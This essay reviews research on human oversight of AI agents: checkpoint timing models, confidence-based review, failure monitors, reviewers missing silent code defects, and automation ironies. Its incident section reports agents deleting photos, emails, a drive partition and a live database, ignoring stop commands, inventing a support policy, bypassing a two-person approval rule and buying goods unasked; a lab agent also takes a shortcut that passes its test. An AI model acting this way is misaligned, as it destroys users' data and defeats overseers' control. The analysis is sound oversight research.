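Shen and colleagues also ran their agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28. For those 28, the most useful check would have been before the run, when someone could have decided not to give the agent the task.

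### How often to interrupt

If errors tend to come early and spread, a person should check the agent's work before it finishes, but every interruption takes time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when interrupting is worthwhile. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Most checked whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

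The model estimates the time this routine takes. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P × T\*(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m, j) + T\*(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the result at step j, and P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is correct. T\*(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers each step m where the first error could be, and Q(m) is the probability that it is there. If the first error is at step m, the user spends D(m) finding it and F(m) explaining the correction, the agent spends R(m, j) redoing steps m to j, and the task then continues from the last correct step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest total expected time.

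One of the test tasks shows why the position of the error matters. The agent had to fill a shopping cart in eight steps, each with an 87.5 per cent chance of being right, so its chance of getting all eight right was 34 per cent. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the error is at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 (chosen here for illustration) reduces that to three steps and 60 seconds. If the error is at step 8, the check after step 4 only adds time.

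The user study found this pattern. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, sometimes with the model's checkpoints and sometimes with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late.

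These savings probably overstate what users of a reliable agent would gain. Each participant saw seven runs, six of which contained an error. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right would complete the eight-step task correctly 92 per cent of the time, so most of the checks would only slow the user down. The model accounts for this by placing fewer checkpoints as accuracy rises, but the study did not test this.

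Zhou and colleagues also assume that users will recognise a wrong result when they look at it, but participants in their first study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model accounts only for time, so a wrong item in a shopping cart counts the same as a deleted file if both take equally long to redo. The researchers suggest adding other factors and making checks compulsory before high-stakes actions, which would combine their approach with checking by reversibility.

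### Recent errors and stated confidence

Instead of fixing the checkpoints in advance, a supervisor could react to what has happened so far. Yan and colleagues, who described the Azure session, proposed a model in which each error temporarily raises the expected rate of further errors. In a simplified form,

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × exp(−β × (t − tₖ))

λ(t) is the expected error rate at time t, μ is the rate without any recent errors, and tₖ is the time of each past error. An error adds α to the rate, and β determines how quickly the effect fades. With invented values, an agent might normally make 0.02 errors a minute, and each error might add 0.10, with the effect halving every five minutes. The rate would be 0.12 just after an error and 0.045 ten minutes later. The full model also lets an invalid action make a false claim more likely, and the reverse.

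Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict later ones. On 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors, including past errors in the model raised the likelihood it gave to the timing of errors by about 21 per cent per error, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 40 per cent. It also improved predictions on a separate set of 950 task runs. The gain is modest, and it does not show that one error causes the next, because a hard session would produce a cluster of errors even if each had its own cause.

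They then used a simulation to work out when a person should take over. It assumes that checking weakens the chain of errors while the person is in charge, but the person's time counts heavily against a strategy's score, and each handover also lowers it. The best strategy was to take control after a burst of errors and hand it back once things had been quiet for a while. This scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

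The right amount of supervision depended heavily on the model's assumptions. In runs that began under the agent's control, people were in charge 0.9 per cent of the time when errors had half the standard effect on later errors, 46 per cent at the standard setting and 74 per cent at one and a half times that setting. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25 per cent below the standard to 25 per cent above it cut people's share of the time in charge from 76 to 14 per cent. A company would therefore need good estimates of both quantities before it could use the model to set staffing.

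Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor sees each error as soon as it happens. That was true of the failed file read in the Azure session, but not of the false claim about npm, which looked like an ordinary progress report. In the website run, the supervisor would have seen no errors until step 23 and left the agent in charge.

An agent's own confidence can reveal some errors that produce no visible sign. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Answers below a chosen threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

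R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right.

GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent, so a company comparing only their accuracy would see no real difference. But to meet a reliability target of 76 per cent, a clinician had to review 147 of the 375 final test cases (39.2 per cent) for GPT-5.4 and 111 (29.6 per cent) for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

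For both systems, choosing cases by confidence worked better than choosing them at random. Chatrath and colleagues set each threshold to give an estimated reliability of at least 81 per cent, which left a safety margin. By the formula, clinicians choosing cases at random would have had to review about 48 per cent of them to reach 81 per cent reliability with either system. Using confidence therefore reduced their work by about a fifth with GPT-5.4 and about two-fifths with Sonnet 5.

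No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90 per cent, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90 per cent. If clinicians got only 80 per cent right, the same thresholds would lower reliability by 3.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Sonnet 5.

A confidence threshold is also likely to miss a predictable kind of error. If agents are confident when they misapply a familiar rule, as Alexander's pilots were, those errors will pass the threshold. Oversight would then still need automatic checks on rules as well as checks based on confidence.

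### Recognising a new situation in time

Reviewers can prioritize new situations only if someone or something identifies them during the run. Assigning a level afterwards can help to improve the agent, but it is too late to guide reviewers during that run. No published study appears to have tested whether software can assign the levels during a run.

The closest evidence covers failures in general and is discouraging. *Failure as a Process* tested a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that read the first part of a run and judged whether the run had already passed the point of no return. Its warnings were right 82 per cent of the time, but it caught at best 28.8 per cent of the cases. Its median warning time was zero, and it flagged fewer than 9 per cent of failures before the point of no return. Giving the monitor the task's requirements as well as the task's name helped most when the agent had ignored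 requirements. The share of these failures it caught rose from 3 to 22 per cent, so a human reviewer would presumably need the requirements too.

Skill at explaining failures may not carry over to preventing them. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, a supervising model saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failed runs afterwards, when it could see the whole record and knew the run had failed, but it was the weakest of five as a live supervisor. People who are good at coding finished trajectories by level may find this much harder halfway through a run.

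Part of the difficulty is that signs of failure in conversations and agent runs are few and tend to appear late, as *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations predict failure earlier than its visible behaviour does, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot inspect these activations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that predictors may also be detecting hard tasks instead of failing runs.

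Levels might be easier to detect than failures, because whether a situation is new does not depend on how the run will end. Before each step, software could search the agent's instructions for a procedure that covers the case and flag the step if it finds none. This is the same marker that the coding procedure uses. The check would flag many steps the agent handles well, and it would miss cases where a procedure seems to apply but doesn't, such as the refund for a recalled product.

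A change in the agent's level of cognitive control could also trigger a human check. A failed step, a new plan or a second unsuccessful repair in the agent's record may signal such a change.

The first failed step is a poor trigger for human review. Visible error signals occurred in 74 per cent of the successful coding runs and 72 per cent of the failed ones. A reviewer called in at the first signal would have joined about 450 successful runs and 850 failed ones. About 65 per cent of those runs failed, compared with 66 per cent of all runs, so the signal alone did not help predict which runs would fail.

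Whether the agent responded to an error signal was more informative. Agents acted on at least one signal in 92 per cent of successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37 per cent of failed ones. If these are shares of the runs that had a signal, about 94 per cent of the runs without such a response failed. Some of the error signals came too late to help, so an alarm based on them would often be late too.

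A long repair could also trigger a human check. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and unsuccessful ones 12. In 24 per cent of failed runs, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. A person called in after five or six steps of unsuccessful repair would arrive at about the point in Reason's sequence where familiar remedies have run out and the problem needs a new diagnosis.

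An alarm does not always have to go to a person. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) used early alarms to stop a coding agent and make it try again while keeping its edits, which raised its success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent. When the agent started from scratch after the same alarms, its success rate was only 66.8 per cent. A company could allow one automatic retry before alerting a person, provided the agent has not done anything irreversible.

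Triggers based on changes of level will miss an agent that should have changed level but did not. The agent building the website stayed at the routine level because it received no signal that the first command had failed. Such triggers therefore work best alongside checks that do not depend on the agent detecting a problem.

### Combining the rules

Several recent frameworks combine these approaches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automating low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, new or low-confidence. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes fixed checkpoints for predefined actions and reviews that the software triggers when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. OpenAI's monitor of whole trajectories can also trigger such reviews.

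People overseeing the refund agents should check the highest-stakes steps first. A person would approve any refund above a set amount before the money leaves, and would see the evidence for the agent's conclusion as well as the payment details. For everything else, software would compare order numbers and enforce the written limits. On long tasks, someone would check the agent's main assumptions early, while they are still easy to correct. Reviewers would then use the level of cognitive control to help divide their remaining time, giving priority to cases that no procedure covers and repairs that have gone on too long.

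The shop should also review a small random sample of the steps that none of these rules select. Otherwise it will learn error rates only for the steps the rules do select, and it will still be guessing the rates it puts into the formula for the rest.

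## Can people catch what they are asked to check?

Sending reviewers the cases that no procedure covers helps only if they judge those cases well. In the invented figures for the shop, reviewing new situations was the best use of time only if reviewers caught at least about a third of the errors in them. Dividing the work this way may lower the share of those errors they catch.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to the operator's problems instead of removing them. Engineers automate the ordinary running of the plant and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are rare and difficult. These conditions can become even harder to handle because the operator loses the daily practice that kept her skilled and aware of what the plant was doing.

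The shop's plan has the same weakness. A clerk who used to process sixty refunds a day might now see only three, all unusual. She would soon lose track of which products customers were returning and which errors the payment service often produced, so she would find it harder to judge whether the agent was right when it reported that an account was closed. She would also do more of her checking at the knowledge-based level, where people correct the smallest share of their own errors.

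Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Bainbridge wanted computers to support operators with advice, better displays and relief from heavy workloads, and did not call for less automation.

Recent experiments test part of her argument by measuring whether people catch an agent's errors, but none followed people long enough to show skills fading.

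### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

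The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each format came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the plan, so a reader may spot a mistake in the plan but miss a slip in carrying it out.

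For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the standard display for four and the new interface for the other four. With the new interface, the average time to identify a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds, and overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent.

That gain amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

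The checklist may have encouraged this confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. With only 12 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest prompting reviewers to think harder before they accept an answer. Another remedy would be to tick a requirement only after checking the evidence separately.

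### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's first version was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions included a warning that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

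Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher in the tasks where they fixed it.

Most of them had tried to check the code, as the table shows.

| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
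| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects by different routes, such as reading and editing the code directly.

In one task, an agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

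The researchers planted this defect, but if an agent made the same error on its own, it would probably count as a rule-based mistake, since the requirements covered refunds. People who were sent only new situations would never see it. Having people review every such program would not help much, given how many defects these participants missed. It would be better to have someone write the refund test once and let software run it every time.

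More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Still, the pattern supports Bainbridge's concern, because it suggests that experience in delegating work to agents does not replace practice in programming.

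Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, people reviewing a reliable agent will do worse than these participants, whose agent got its first version wrong two-thirds of the time.

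Feedback may help more than warnings. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They chose better checks and interpreted what they found better, but did not check more often. Practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so a company could not use it to decide which reviews need a second look.

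Developers take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that some developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that the agent would do what its plan described. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, code that developers left almost entirely to agents introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone, though the projects may have differed in other ways. An automatic scanner found these weaknesses, so developers could have run one before accepting the code.

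Developers know about the risk but do not want to watch everything. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that software should show what a passed check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested, but they have not yet tried this with users.

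### What scientists noticed

People did better in a setting where they kept doing part of the work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of agents at a large X-ray facility. The agents ran the instrument, analysed the measurements and chose where on the sample to measure next. Afterwards, a language model traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each recorded error.

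Between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved more than one participant. The scientist's errors were mostly slips, misread statuses and poor estimates, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten. The agents caught these by checking files and calibration data.

The scientist often caught results that made no physical sense. In one case, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a map of the sample that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. Another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

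These cases suggest dividing the checking between agents and people by kind of evidence as well as by level. Agents can compare a statement with thousands of lines of records, while an expert can see that a picture looks wrong. The scientist had also proposed many of the ideas and knew what the sample should look like, and so had more context than someone who sees only the exceptions.

The study cannot measure the share of errors the scientist caught, because its records include only errors that somebody noticed. It covers one scientist and one facility. Human annotators and other language models checked samples of the labels and broadly supported the finding that most corrections involved several participants.

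In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) found similar strengths and limits in a biology laboratory that tests coding agents. They distinguish steering an agent before a run, monitoring it during the run and auditing its work afterwards.

Auditing an agent's steps can reveal shortcuts that a test of its answer misses. In one task, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The laboratory's procedure is to average the measurements for each fly and then average across flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test, and the team discovered the shortcut only by reconstructing the agent's steps. This can take a long time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces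 of US presidents.

People can monitor an agent without reading all that text. The lead researcher on the fly project plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could still look right if every label was off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between programming languages that start counting at zero and those that start at one. Software is better suited to checking for this kind of error.

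The team debated how much of the method to include in the instructions that steer the agent. Sparse instructions leave the agent to guess more, while full ones take a scientist's time to write and may give away the solution the test is meant to elicit. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with full ones. In Rasmussen's terms, writing down the method can turn a new situation into one with a known procedure, so the expert does the difficult thinking before the run instead of during a hurried review.

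Passi and Singh argue that a pause button achieves little unless the person using it knows the agent's limits, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and show cues suited to the task instead of the full log. They also recommend that employers give reviewers time, training, access to records and the authority to stop an agent. They base these proposals on observation and interviews and do not test them in their report.

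### Seeing, stopping and undoing

A reviewer who recognises an error may still be unable to do anything about it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts the 695 incidents in its collection into 12 types of failure and examines what the people involved could know, see, stop and undo.

Customers of the coding company Cursor did not know that "Sam", who answered their support requests, was an AI agent, and they believed a policy it had invented was official. A user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Another user watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop, using her phone. It did not stop, and by the time she reached her computer it had deleted more than 200. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing temporary files for one project when it erased an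 entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

More attentive users could not have prevented all of this harm. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Approval steps can also fail. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, which led to an outage of about thirteen hours.

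All 12 types of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy. The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent worked alone between points of human involvement. They conclude that reducing autonomy changes the form a failure takes instead of preventing failure.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The researchers acknowledge that they built the types from mostly low-autonomy incidents, which makes it less surprising that every type appears at both levels. Public reports also can't show how often failures occur or whether lower autonomy makes them rarer. People lacked time to intervene in 60 incidents, 54 of them at high autonomy. This fits the idea that autonomy leaves people less time to act, but it doesn't measure the risk.

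The cases better support the design changes the researchers propose, because they show which controls users lacked. Users need options between letting an agent do everything and switching it off. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had been allowed only to search, it would have returned a list. Likewise, a user can restore a deleted file only if the agent is limited to deletions that leave a copy.

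### Keeping reviewers in practice

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi take Bainbridge's argument further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who approve an agent's work all day grow tired, stop questioning it and lose the skills they need to judge it.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the next version produces more confident summaries that are easier to skim. Those summaries would make careful review even less likely.

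This is a position paper, and nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop. Much of its evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of automation or from people using chatbots. Passi also co-wrote the fieldwork report and the study of developers, so the three works are not independent. The coding experiment supports the narrower claim that attention lapses after a success, but did not measure skill loss.

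Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts during the run and the person has to keep up. Participants in the coding experiment improved after feedback, which gives the objection some support, but outside an experiment reviewers rarely learn which errors they missed.

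The authors agree that better tools are necessary but doubt that they will be enough to solve the problem. The web-agent study supports this doubt, because its new interface saved time without helping people catch more wrong answers. A tool that looks for contrary evidence might do better. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent checker could have caught many of the failures in their 95 runs by reading the evidence that agents had ignored, though they did not test one.

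Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-aligned agents would still need human oversight, because current regulations require it and training on human approval cannot correct errors that people approve. More reliable agents would do less harm overall, but they would also give reviewers less practice in finding the errors that remain.

Several of their remedies would suit the shop. Reviewers could record their own decision on an unusual refund before seeing the agent's, so that they don't simply agree with it. They could also process some ordinary refunds each week without the agent, and take breaks or rotate between tasks. The shop should not judge reviewers by how many cases they approve. These measures take time, and early evidence suggests that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

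The shop could also plant known errors among the cases and count how many its reviewers catch, though it would have to block the planted refunds before any money left. This would replace the guessed detection rate in the formula with a measured one and give reviewers feedback they rarely get. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge staff instead of improving the system. Occasional planted errors would also do little to keep reviewers attentive if the effect of a visible failure fades as quickly as it seemed to in the coding experiment, but they would still measure how attentive reviewers were.
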